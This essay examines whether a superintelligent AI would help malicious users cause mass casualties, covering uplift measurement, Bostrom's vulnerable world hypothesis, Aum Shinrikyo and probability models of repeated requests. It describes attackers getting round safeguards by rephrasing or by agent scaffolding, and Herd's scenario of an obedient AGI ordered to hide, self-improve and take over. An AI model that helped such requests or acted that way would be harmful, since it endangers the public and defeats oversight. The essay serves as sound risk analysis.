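# Whether a superintelligent system would help malicious users cause catastrophe, and how much help it would be

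## The question and its terms

AI safety is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. One concern in the field is the misuse of a superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms humans at nearly every cognitive task. None exists yet. The worry is that such a system would make the abilities of the best scientists and engineers available to anyone who can type a request, including the few people who want to kill on a vast scale.

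*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) considers a scenario in which a doomsday cult member asks a superintelligence to design a weapon that could kill most people, and to help make and release it. The scenario raises the questions of whether the system would help and whether its help would be enough for the attack to succeed. On one view, the first malicious person to ask may succeed. The usual reply is that defenders can ask the same system how to stop the attack.

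A request for help in killing very many people, or in disabling what a society depends on, is a catastrophic request. Five conditions must all hold before one ends in catastrophe:

1. Someone asks. A person or group must want the catastrophe and have access to the system.
2. The system complies. Developers fit AI systems with safeguards, meaning trained refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits. The request must get past them or reach a system that lacks them.
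3. The plan is sound. What the system proposes must work in the world as well as on paper.
4. Someone can carry the plan out. The requester, or the system acting for the requester, must obtain the materials, do the practical work and deliver the result.
5. The defence fails. Police, suppliers, security teams and health services must miss the attack, or respond too late to contain it.

Most objections to the scenario amount to denying one of the five. Nielsen's imagined sceptic replies that developers will train the system to refuse, that the weapon may be biologically impossible, that nobody really wants the end of the world, and that institutions will intervene with superintelligent help of their own. The sceptic also asks what help AI gives that a search engine doesn't. This is a different kind of objection, because here the sceptic accepts that an attack might happen and denies only that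 AI makes it more likely.

The chance that a given person causes a catastrophe in this way is a product of five probabilities, where each factor assumes that the conditions before it hold:

P(catastrophe) = P(someone asks) × P(system complies) × P(plan is sound) × P(someone carries it out) × P(defence fails)

One very small factor keeps the whole product small, so a sceptic needs to show only that one of the conditions is very unlikely. But repeated requests raise the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that once a person has asked, each of the other four conditions holds half the time. A single request then succeeds one time in sixteen, and the chance that at least one of fifty independent requests succeeds is about 96%. Real requests would not be independent, because they would meet the same safeguards and defenders, and fifty attempts against a filter that works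 may all fail. That lowers the chance of at least one success, but it also means that a flaw one requester can exploit is probably open to many.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) accounts for repeated attempts. It breaks the risk from a type of misuse into the number of people who attempt it, how often each tries in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage a successful attack does. It first estimates these numbers for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then use their judgment to adjust the estimates based on a model's benchmark scores and similar evidence. Damage needs a separate estimate because an attack can achieve the attacker's aim and still fall far short of a catastrophe.

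### Superintelligence and the systems of late 2026

Definitions of superintelligence differ somewhat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as a system "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Nielsen adds that the system can also act in the physical world. This addition matters to the argument because a system that can run laboratories and move goods can carry out part of its own plan, while one that can only think still needs people to act for it. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* points out that neither version has an agreed technical threshold.

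Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, directs US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". For now the two terms mean the same thing in law, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). A federal document about "Super Intelligence" may therefore concern ordinary software rather than a superintelligent system.

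In the research sense, the strongest systems of late 2026 are superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped a mathematician at the company prove the hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, and that two bodies behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the result. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's own estimates that its agents completed only 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention, and 35% of those lasting four to eight hours. How soon superintelligence will arrive is disputed, and Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts expect it as soon as 2027.

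### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Misalignment is harm that a system causes by pursuing something its user or developer did not want. The cult scenario is misuse, because the user wants a massacre and the system helps with it.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats misuse and misalignment as separate routes to harm, alongside mistakes and "structural" risks, a broad category that includes harms arising from interactions among many people and AI systems. According to the paper, ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should deal with most mistakes, because a mistake involves no adversary. Misuse involves an adversary who can respond to a refusal by rephrasing the request, switching to another system or trying again later, so a safeguard that works well against accidents may do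 poorly against someone looking for its weak points.

Progress on misalignment does not automatically reduce misuse and may increase it, because a system that follows its user's intentions more faithfully is also more useful to a malicious user. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse of future general-purpose AI, but that some approaches to alignment would, in principle, not do so. Their position allows for a system that obeys ordinary requests and refuses to help with a massacre, but gives no reason to expect one by default.

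### Advice and action

An AI system can help by telling a person what to do, or it can do some of the work itself. An agent is a system that plans, uses software or laboratory equipment, and acts on the results. A review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, includes a harmless example of each kind of help. CRISPR-GPT, which plans gene-editing experiments, guided junior researchers who then did the experiments successfully. Coscientist, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, designed chemical reactions and ran them on automated equipment.

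If a system only gives advice, the requester's own skill still limits what they can do with it. Someone has to understand the instructions, notice when a step has failed and work out why. An agent can do some of this work itself. In a cyberattack, where every step may happen on computers, it could in principle do nearly all of it. A biological attack requires more physical work by people or machines.

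Chan and colleagues note that the software around a model can make it more capable, and can even obtain help that the model alone would withhold. A safety test that covers only a chatbot's answers may therefore underestimate how much an agent built on the same model could help a malicious user.

### Uplift and the baseline

Uplift is how much an AI system increases a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task. The baseline is the same person's chance with only their other tools, which usually include internet search.

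Suppose a hundred people try to mend a dishwasher with the manual, a search engine and some videos, and forty succeed. Another hundred people of similar ability have all of that and a chatbot, and sixty succeed. The baseline is 40% and the uplift is 20 percentage points. The chatbot may have given excellent instructions to all sixty, but about forty of them would have managed anyway. Even a flawless explanation provides no uplift if the reader still cannot get the pump out.

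*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) expresses uplift as a ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it. In the dishwasher example, the ratio is 1.5. If performance without AI is zero, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a warning that the system has made a previously incapable person capable. The ratio is convenient for comparing tasks, but it doesn't show how large the risk is. A rise from one chance in a million to five in a million gives a ratio of 5, and so does a rise from 10% to 50%. Estimating the likelihood of a catastrophe requires the absolute chances and the number of people who might try.

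Vaccaro and colleagues also want every uplift study to test the AI system working alone, to show whether the person contributes anything. With today's models, that depends on the task. With a superintelligence, the person might contribute little beyond the intent to cause harm, and the system's solo performance would then be more informative than any comparison between groups of volunteers.

The choice of baseline can change the answer. If the baseline includes last year's AI models, each new release may add only a little, even while the total help available to an attacker keeps growing. Developers' own rules can also be imprecise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one developer's threshold for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which a model crosses when it gives a non-expert "material uplift" beyond publicly available research and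 tools. The developer puts no number on "material", so two evaluators could disagree about whether the same trial shows that a model has crossed the threshold.

AI can also raise the number of attempts without improving any of them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calls this "volume uplift" and defines it as the total number of attempts with AI divided by the total without it, where each total is the number of attackers times the attempts each one makes. Twice as many attackers each making three times as many attempts would give a volume uplift of six. In terms of the five conditions, AI may lead more people to ask.

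### Who is asking

The cultist in the scenario could be working alone or representing a wealthy organisation with its own chemists, and would need different things from the system in each case. Three kinds of requester cover most of the range.

A lone novice has little or no training in the relevant field and no colleagues. According to Chan and colleagues, lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, and their lack of expertise and practical skill still limits them. Novices have the most to gain in relative terms because they start with little. They are also the most numerous, which is why developers' thresholds often refer to non-experts.

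An organised group can divide the work, pool skills and pay for equipment, so it can act on better information more easily than an individual can. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult on which Nielsen models his requester, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific expertise, and ran programmes to develop chemical and biological weapons. Its attacks killed dozens of people. Whether better advice would have enabled it to kill millions is a fair test of how much competence, rather than intent, has been the limiting factor.

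A state already employs specialists, so AI may add relatively little to what it can do. Chan and colleagues warn that a modest improvement could still have a larger absolute effect if a state has it, because the state can combine it with laboratories, automation and trained staff. Because states also have territory and populations to lose, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence between major powers, but they propose keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists altogether. The claim that the first malicious person to ask may succeed applies mostly to novices and groups, whom threats of retaliation may not deter.

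Insiders can fall into any of these categories. A laboratory employee with authorised access to materials may need very little help from an AI system, and Chan and colleagues observe that safeguards in the model do less to stop such a person.

Models of cyber risk already separate attackers by skill. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses five tiers. It assumes that AI at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview raises success rates in the lower three but gives no material uplift to state-level operations, which depend on rare access to targets, long-term stealth and strategic intent. It also assumes that AI draws less skilled attackers towards elite targets, where most of them fail. These assumptions need checking against real attacks, but they show how an average across all attackers could mislead, since AI might increase the number of attacks while lowering the share that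 succeed.

### Why evidence from present models is indirect

Nobody can run an experiment on a superintelligence, so every measurement comes from a weaker system. How well a result applies to a superintelligence depends on which condition it concerns. If a current model helps novices write better plans, a superintelligence that complied would presumably help them more. But if a current model doesn't improve their plans, a more capable one still might. Refusal rates are even harder to project because they depend on how developers train a system and who controls it.

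Physical obstacles may be more likely to remain for a superintelligence. Nielsen accepts that it would still be subject to physics, chemistry, biology and economics. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, believes that superintelligence is arriving but says that models still lack domain-specific know-how, "plumbing, and experimentation" (Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). A person trying to build a weapon would need all of these. Wang expects AI to overcome such gaps, but a study of 2026 models cannot establish how quickly.

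Ethics also limits the evidence. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon and count how many succeed, so they use safer tasks that require similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that performance on these substitutes does not always predict performance on the real task. A volunteer paid for an afternoon is also a poor stand-in for someone who has given years to a cause, and the average result in a trial may be a poor guide to what the most determined user could do.

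Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in practice than the forecasts imply. The data cover ordinary research and technical work inside AI companies, so they don't measure anyone's ability to cause a catastrophe. But they are a good reason to be wary of assuming that a high test score would translate into a working attack.

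Studies with human participants also go out of date quickly, because they can take months to plan, run and analyse, and developers release new models in the meantime. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using the relationship between benchmark scores and uplift in older models to estimate the uplift from newer ones, with human trials as spot checks. That might work for the next version of a chatbot, but applying it to a superintelligence would mean extrapolating the relationship far beyond any system on which researchers had tested it.

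## Why one malicious request might be enough

The fear that a single person could devastate a civilisation is older than today's AI. In the *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put extreme destruction within reach of individuals and small groups. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, but Joy thought the new technologies would need neither rare materials nor large facilities. The British astronomer Martin Rees made a similar case a few years later in his book *Our Final Century*. In a talk published in the New Statesman (2014), he recalled that he hadn't expected humanity to wipe itself out, but had thought it would be lucky to avoid devastation. He also said that "the global village will have its village idiots" in an interview on the website of CSER, a Cambridge research centre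 that studies existential risk.

Neither argument needs a superintelligence. More recent writers have added one, and the argument now rests on four premises:

1. Some technology would let one person or a small group cause a catastrophe, and it would have to work only once.
2. A superintelligence could discover that technology, or make it usable by people without the training it now takes.
3. At least one person with access to the system wants the catastrophe, and no threat of punishment would stop them.
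4. Neither the system's safeguards nor society's defences stop the attempt.

If all four conditions hold, the first such person to ask may succeed. The first three depend on what is physically possible, what the system can do and what people want. The fourth depends on how developers build and release the system and how defenders use it.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. Nobody can put a ball back either, because people can't un-invent a technology.

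Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed the idea of extracting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only some glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

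Before 1933, nobody could have known whether nuclear weapons would be hard or easy to make. If they had been easy to make from materials such as glass and metal, Szilard could not have kept the method secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, and others would have discovered it independently. Once the method was known, governments could hardly have removed glass and metal from the economy. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists, people seeking revenge and people who wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

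The hypothesis itself is that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, even things that nearly everyone opposes.
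- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, especially where states see vital interests at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Most pursue ordinary self-interest, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. This is less severe than extinction but worse than anything in modern history. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic together killed less than half that share of humanity.

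The danger in Bostrom's hypothesis that matters for malicious requests is what he calls a Type-1 vulnerability. Destruction becomes so easy that the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, will almost certainly bring it about. His hypothesis also covers other dangers, such as arms races in which whoever strikes first wins, but those involve governments responding to bad incentives.

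How easy an attack must be to threaten civilisation depends on how much damage each attack does. Bostrom imagines a crude nuclear device that five semi-skilled people could build in a year. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. He then imagines that such a group could, in the same time, make a biological agent able to kill billions after release at a single point. In that case, he thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years.

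One malicious request is enough only with biological weapons, because a disease can spread from one attack to the rest of the world. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, they would devastate civilisation through hundreds of separate attackers, each destroying a city without needing to coordinate. This is why writers who worry about a single malicious user usually have biology in mind.

Bostrom thinks ordinary protections work badly against such a technology. Censorship does not stop people from rediscovering it independently. Controls on materials help only if the ingredients are scarce. Deterrence fails against people who don't mind dying or being caught. That leaves preventive policing intrusive enough to catch nearly every attempt during preparation.

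Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, a later restatement of the argument, takes the same position.

### What a superintelligence adds

Nielsen calls the technology in the first premise a "recipe for ruin". It must be cheap, easy to make and deploy, and capable of ending humanity or killing more than about 90% of people. The claim that such a recipe exists is considerably narrower than Bostrom's hypothesis, although Nielsen treats the two as the same. A technology that killed a fifth of humanity would meet Bostrom's standard but fall far short of Nielsen's. An arms race between governments could also make Bostrom's hypothesis true, even if no recipe were available to anyone else. Someone can therefore think that the world is vulnerable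 in Bostrom's sense and still doubt that a recipe for ruin exists.

Nielsen agrees with an imagined sceptic that the worry here is more about scientific ingenuity than AI, since whether a recipe for catastrophe exists is a fact about the universe. But he thinks a superintelligence could quickly find recipes that people would otherwise have taken centuries to discover, or would never have discovered. It would also reduce the expertise and resources needed to use them.

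That second effect could undermine one of the few reassuring points in Bostrom's account. He expects that some dangerous technologies would be hard to use at first, so for several years only specialists in certain laboratories could misuse them. Screening those specialists would allow time to prepare other defences. A system able to coach beginners through the work could shorten or eliminate that period.

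In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the computer scientists who developed modern machine learning, considers a related case in which a person deliberately builds an autonomous AI system and gives it the goal of destroying humanity. Once a method for building such a system is widely accessible, he argues, one or a few genocidal people are enough to cause a catastrophe. He points out that anger, hatred, sociopathy and psychosis already drive some people to violence. The harm they do is limited today because they are somewhat rare and generally lack the means to cause a global catastrophe, but AI could give them those means. In Bengio's scenario the system escapes human control only because a person wanted it to, so the harm begins as misuse.

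Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* adds that the danger from a technology depends on both how powerful it is and how many people can use it. Few people can obtain nuclear material, but almost anyone can type an instruction to an AI system in ordinary language, without knowing how to program.

### Motive and ability

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability, which seldom occur in the same person and may be negatively correlated. Someone capable of making a biological weapon probably has a doctorate, discipline, a promising career and a lot to lose. Someone who wants to kill strangers at random is more likely to be disturbed and unskilled.

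To illustrate how much protection this gives with invented numbers, suppose that one person in ten thousand has the ability to cause a catastrophe and one in ten million has the motive. If the two were unrelated, only one person in a hundred billion would have both, so a world of eight billion people would most likely have no such person. A negative correlation makes such a person rarer still. If AI gave everyone the ability, all 800 people with the motive would have both.

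Amodei fears that a powerful AI system will work like technical support, guiding an average person through a complicated process over weeks or months and helping to correct mistakes. This would give a disturbed loner the capability of a trained virologist.

Amodei mentions Theodore Kaczynski and Bruce Ivins as exceptions to the pattern. Kaczynski, a mathematician, sent bombs by post and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001. Amodei also acknowledges evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated, which looks like a problem for his argument. He answers that this is to be expected if attacks are hard, because only capable people succeed at them. The known attackers will then be capable even if most people with the motive are not. The perpetrators of crimes that take little skill, such as school shootings,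 are different.

This explanation is plausible, but it makes the claim hard to test. Amodei gives no count of the people who wanted to commit a massacre but lacked the skill. They would be hard to count because most of them never attempt anything that the authorities would record.

### How the number of requesters changes the odds

The argument does not need any one requester to be likely to succeed. Let N be the number of people who make catastrophic requests in earnest, and let q be the chance that any one of them succeeds, allowing for refusals, bad plans, practical failure and defence. Each person fails with probability 1 − q. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all N fail is (1 − q) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

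P = 1 − (1 − q)^N

For illustration, suppose an AI system has 1.2 billion users and one in ten million makes a catastrophic request. That gives 120 requesters (N). If each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds (P) is about 70%. If each has a 0.01% chance, P is about 1.2%. The table shows how P changes with ten times fewer or ten times more requesters.

| Requesters (N) | P if q = 0.01% | P if q = 1% |
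|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.12% | 11% |
| 120 | 1.2% | 70% |
| 1,200 | 11% | over 99.99% |

P depends almost entirely on N multiplied by q, the expected number of successes. When that number is well below one, P is nearly equal to it, so a tenfold cut in either N or q cuts P about tenfold. This fits Bengio's remark that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability of catastrophe by almost as much. When the expected number of successes is large, a tenfold cut reduces P much less. In the right-hand column, cutting the number of requesters from 1,200 to 120 still leaves a 70% chance of catastrophe.

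In a footnote about people leaking dangerous secrets, Bostrom makes the general point that if each person has some independent chance of acting alone, the probability that somebody acts approaches certainty as the number of people grows. But that number may have to be large. With q at 0.01%, it takes about 6,900 requesters for P to reach 50%.

The risk adds up over time as well as across people. If 120 new people made such requests every year, each with a 0.01% chance of success, the chance of at least one success over 50 years would be about 45%. Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he thinks the risk of a major attack is serious when added up over millions of people and a few years. Bostrom notes that a period of vulnerability can also end, for example when protective technology becomes affordable. The total risk therefore depends on how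 long the period lasts.

The formula also assumes that one success is enough. With 120 requesters and q at 1%, the expected number of successes is 1.2. That would be a calamity if each success caused a pandemic that killed billions, but if each destroyed one city, the result would be terrible and civilisation would survive.

### When attempts are not independent

The 70% figure assumes independent attempts, but real requesters would face the same safeguards and defenders. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the system has a flaw that lets every attempt succeed, and that otherwise every attempt fails. Each person still has a 1% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of 120 people succeeds falls from 70% to 1%, because they all succeed or fail together.

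Differences between the requesters, by contrast, raise the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose that 118 of the 120 have no chance and the other two have a 60% chance each. The average is still 1%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 84%. An average across all requesters can therefore understate the risk from a capable few. If Amodei is right about motive and ability, AI would make such people more common.

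Bostrom suggests that after one attack of a new kind, the idea becomes prominent and others are more likely to try it. Amodei notes that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings became more common in the following decades. He concludes that killers were copying each other, because no change in technology explains the shift. A failed or limited attack could therefore increase N by advertising the method. It could also reduce q by alerting developers, suppliers and police. Which effect would be larger probably depends on how quickly defenders could block the method.

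For these reasons, the formula is better for showing how the risk changes with N and q than for forecasting. Anyone who uses it to give a single probability of catastrophe has to say what the requesters have in common.

### Few people want everyone dead

Nielsen defends the third premise against the objection that hardly anyone wants a catastrophe on this scale by citing a long history of individuals and groups who have tried to end the world. Many were seriously mentally ill. Some meant to die with everyone else, while others expected to survive as a chosen few and build something better.

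That history shows that N is not zero, but not how large it is. Bostrom thinks it plausible that "more than one person in a million" belongs to an apocalyptic residual that nothing would deter. He reasons that human character is so diverse that, for almost any reckless or immoral act, some fraction of people would choose it. He offers no survey or other measurement to support the figure. The worked example used a rate ten times lower, which is no better supported. If that rate is off by a factor of ten, P changes from 70% to either 11% or near certainty.

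The number of people who would make a malicious request also depends on which catastrophe they want. Bostrom lists extortion and revenge among the motives for using an easily made nuclear weapon, and Nielsen adds the common desire to dominate others. These motives would lead many more people to ask for help than a wish to kill everyone would. But people who want to extort or dominate others need survivors, so they have little use for a weapon that kills indiscriminately, except perhaps as a threat, which could go wrong. Bostrom compares these attackers to malicious hackers, some of whom have already disabled city services for ransom, but he accepts that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon.

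Counting malicious requests would not establish how many people seriously want to cause a catastrophe. Bengio mentions Chaos-GPT, an AI agent whose creator jokingly instructed it to destroy humanity. Serious requesters would have to be willing to persist, and most people who ask for something terrible may soon lose interest.

Bostrom thinks that reducing the number of people with such motives, for example through better mental health care, would help only a little. Nobody knows how many willing attackers a given technology would require to cause a catastrophe. It might be one, if a single attack could kill everyone, or thousands, if each attack were smaller. He treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers would then prevent disaster only if the number required were between the old total and half of it. Suppose there are 8,000 such people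 in the world, or one in a million, and the number required is between one and 8,000, weighted in the same way. Halving the group would then reduce the risk by about 8%. Bostrom's own estimate is 5% to 10%.

Amodei considers a subtler version of the objection, that people who could use AI to commit mass murder might choose not to. He calls this the best objection and says he has rarely seen anyone raise it. A biological attack may infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and doesn't suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people. It also takes months of work, and most disturbed individuals may not have the patience for it, even with an AI system guiding them.

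He nevertheless regards this as flimsy protection and writes that the motive, however rare, "only has to materialize once." The motives of disturbed people can change for no apparent reason. Ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the 11 September 2001 attackers were. Advances in biology may also make more selective attacks possible, which would remove one reason to avoid them.

That last remark is too strong if it refers to motive alone, because the other conditions for a catastrophe must also hold. Amodei gives good reasons for caution, but they support the claim that N is above zero more than any claim about its size.

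### Aum Shinrikyo

The usual response to examples of people who wanted to cause an apocalypse is that they were not very good at it. Nielsen's example, Aum Shinrikyo, is the most instructive because it had more resources than most such groups and still fell far short of its aims.

The cult began in 1987. It predicted that a nuclear conflict between the United States and Japan would begin the end of the world in 1997 and escalate until it destroyed most of humanity, with the cult's members among the survivors. After failing to win political power in 1990, the leaders moved from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it, although most members did not know this. Besides its chemical and biological programmes, the cult worked on missiles and prospected for uranium on a sheep station it bought in Australia.

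Nielsen quotes the historian Charles Townshend, who writes that police raids on the cult Aum Shinrikyo found enough sarin, a nerve agent, to kill more than four million people. The cult's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people and injured hundreds more, by Amodei's count. The sarin could have killed millions only if it had reached its victims far more efficiently than the cult ever managed.

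The cult's biological programme did worse. Seiichi Endo, a member who had trained in virology at Kyoto University, tried to produce two lethal pathogens. Amodei writes that even Endo lacked the expertise and resources to succeed.

Aum had trained scientists and several years, yet none of its repeated attempts with chemical and biological weapons came close to achieving its aims. A sceptic can take this as evidence that q is very small, since a loner with a chatbot has far fewer resources.

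Nielsen draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that Aum had the intent and the resources but lacked competence, which a superintelligence might supply. Bostrom likewise thinks that Aum and Al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons, would probably have used any they obtained.

The two readings differ on why Aum failed. Endo seems to have failed partly because he lacked knowledge, which better advice might have supplied, and partly because he lacked resources, which advice alone would not have. The cult had working sarin but could not deliver it effectively. A superintelligence might have helped plan the delivery too, though someone would still have had to carry out the plan unnoticed. However, a group with such a system would need fewer specialists, and a small group is easier to hide than a cult with thousands of members. Aum's record is good evidence that intent and money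 were not enough in 1995, but much weaker evidence about a group whose scientific adviser was better than any human expert.

The decades since then can be interpreted in the same two ways. Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. The bet was still unsettled when UnHerd reported on it after the period had passed. A win for Rees would not have shown that anyone caused the casualties on purpose, because the wording covers accidents. No lone attacker has killed a million people, but a short run of failures cannot rule out a dangerous value of q. If q were 10%, ten independent attempts would all fail about 35% of the time.

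### There may be no recipe

The first premise is the most uncertain, and everything else depends on it. If nature offers no cheap way to kill most of humanity, a superintelligence can't provide one, however many people ask. Let v be the probability that a recipe for ruin exists, and let q now mean the chance that one requester succeeds if it does. Then:

P = v(1 − (1 − q)^N)

In the worked example with 120 requesters and a q of 1%, a v of 10% lowers P from about 70% to 7%. A billion requesters would raise P to 10%, but no number of requesters can raise it above v, because they all live in the same universe. They also all ask the same system, so doubt about whether it can find the recipe lowers the limit further.

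Nobody has a reliable estimate of v, and the case for taking it seriously relies on candidates and analogies. One of Nielsen's candidates is the engineered virus in his cult scenario. He says nobody knows whether it could exist, but he points out that each property the cultist asks for occurs in some known virus, and that scientists are gradually getting better at engineering combinations of them.

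Another candidate is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognise them and that they could spread unchecked. Several researchers who had been working towards mirror life have publicly given it up. Amodei cites a 2024 report's conclusion that mirror bacteria "could plausibly be created in the next one to few decades", and stresses that both their creation and their effects are substantially uncertain. Creating them today would be a major scientific project, so they would become a recipe for ruin only if a far more capable system removed most of the difficulty.

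Nielsen's third candidate is a simple nuclear weapon. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, believed that a very simple design was possible. The shortage of fissile material is still an obstacle. Nielsen accepts that such weapons would not directly threaten human existence, but he worries that small groups could set off a larger nuclear war by using them.

The history of science leaves it unclear whether to believe experts who call something impossible. Rutherford was wrong about atomic energy. Admiral William Leahy, a former physics and chemistry teacher who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. But experts have also feared catastrophes that turned out to be physically impossible. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not,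 and the first test in 1945 confirmed this.

Humanity's survival so far is some evidence that black balls are rare. It is weaker evidence about inventions that people could not have made until now, and weaker still about those that only a superintelligence could make. Bostrom warns against confidence that the world is safe, but his hypothesis also covers arms races and much smaller disasters, so somebody could accept his warning and still assign a low probability to a recipe for ruin.

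The value of v also depends on the size of the disaster. Bostrom suggests that if a new technology let an average person kill at least a million people, the death toll might be roughly as likely to stop at one million as at ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. On that view, most technologies that would let one malicious request cause a catastrophe would not let it cause human extinction. So v is higher for smaller catastrophes, and a sceptic who finds extinction far-fetched would still have to address them.

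How much protection is worthwhile also depends on v. Bostrom describes a society in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software watches for suspicious behaviour, and officers can intervene within moments. This might stop a lone attacker even when nothing else could, but it would greatly reduce freedom and could obviously be abused. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Bostrom considers the reason for comprehensive surveillance and global governance to be roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and that he leaves open whether they would be desirable once their dangers are taken into account.

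## Whether the system would comply

Whether a superintelligence would help Nielsen's cultist depends on whom it obeys, if anyone. An intent-aligned system tries to do what its user or operator wants, whatever that is, so if it takes orders from the cultist, it will help design the weapon. A value-aligned system acts on its own values, which rule out serious harm, so it would refuse to help anyone design the weapon, including its own developer.

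Current commercial models follow most user instructions, but their developers have trained them to refuse some, which in effect puts the developer's wishes above the user's. A system trained this way would refuse the cultist only while its developer forbids the request and keeps control of the system. A cultist who owned the system or could alter it would be able to decide what it refuses, as the developer does now.

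### Herd's argument

Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, thinks that most of the first very capable systems will take orders, and that this could be disastrous even if they work exactly as intended. Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems with broad human-level abilities, which he expects to become able to improve themselves. His argument has four steps:

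1. Developers build AGI that follows orders. The people who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values to humanity's average. Herd also thinks that obedience is easier to achieve than good values, and that it leaves more room to correct mistakes.
2. Nobody stops others from building it too. That would take a "pivotal act", such as sabotaging rival projects and then watching the world for new ones. Herd thinks this could fail or escalate to nuclear war, and that the people in charge may not dare to try.
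3. AGI spreads to more and more people.
4. Someone orders an AGI to hide, improve itself, build up its own manufacturing and take over. Whoever does this first probably wins.

Herd compares the last step to a single-round prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players. Everyone would be better off if all held back, but each has a reason to strike first. He expects the worst person to move first, because more ethical people hesitate to risk mass destruction.

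Herd is concerned with a violent seizure of power rather than a cultist's plague, but his first three steps apply to any catastrophic request. If people own systems that obey them, each owner's system is almost certain to comply, and the risk depends mainly on how many owners there are and what they want. Herd points out that the world has survived a nuclear standoff with only nine participants. He thinks a handful of governments with superintelligences might manage a similar standoff for a while, but that unchecked spread would eventually put AGI "in the hands of teenagers and other malcontents".

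His first step is more convincing about obedience to owners than about obedience to customers. A company may want a system that obeys the company, but it has little to gain from one that obeys every customer, and a massacre planned with its product would probably ruin it. So obedient systems could become standard and still refuse the cultist's catastrophic orders, unless the cultist can get a copy of one.

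### Replies to Herd

One commenter on Herd's post saw a contradiction, arguing that if the first attack wins, a pivotal act should also be feasible because it needs the same capabilities. Herd agreed that the capabilities are the same but replied that decent people might put off a bloody and dangerous act until someone worse had attacked.

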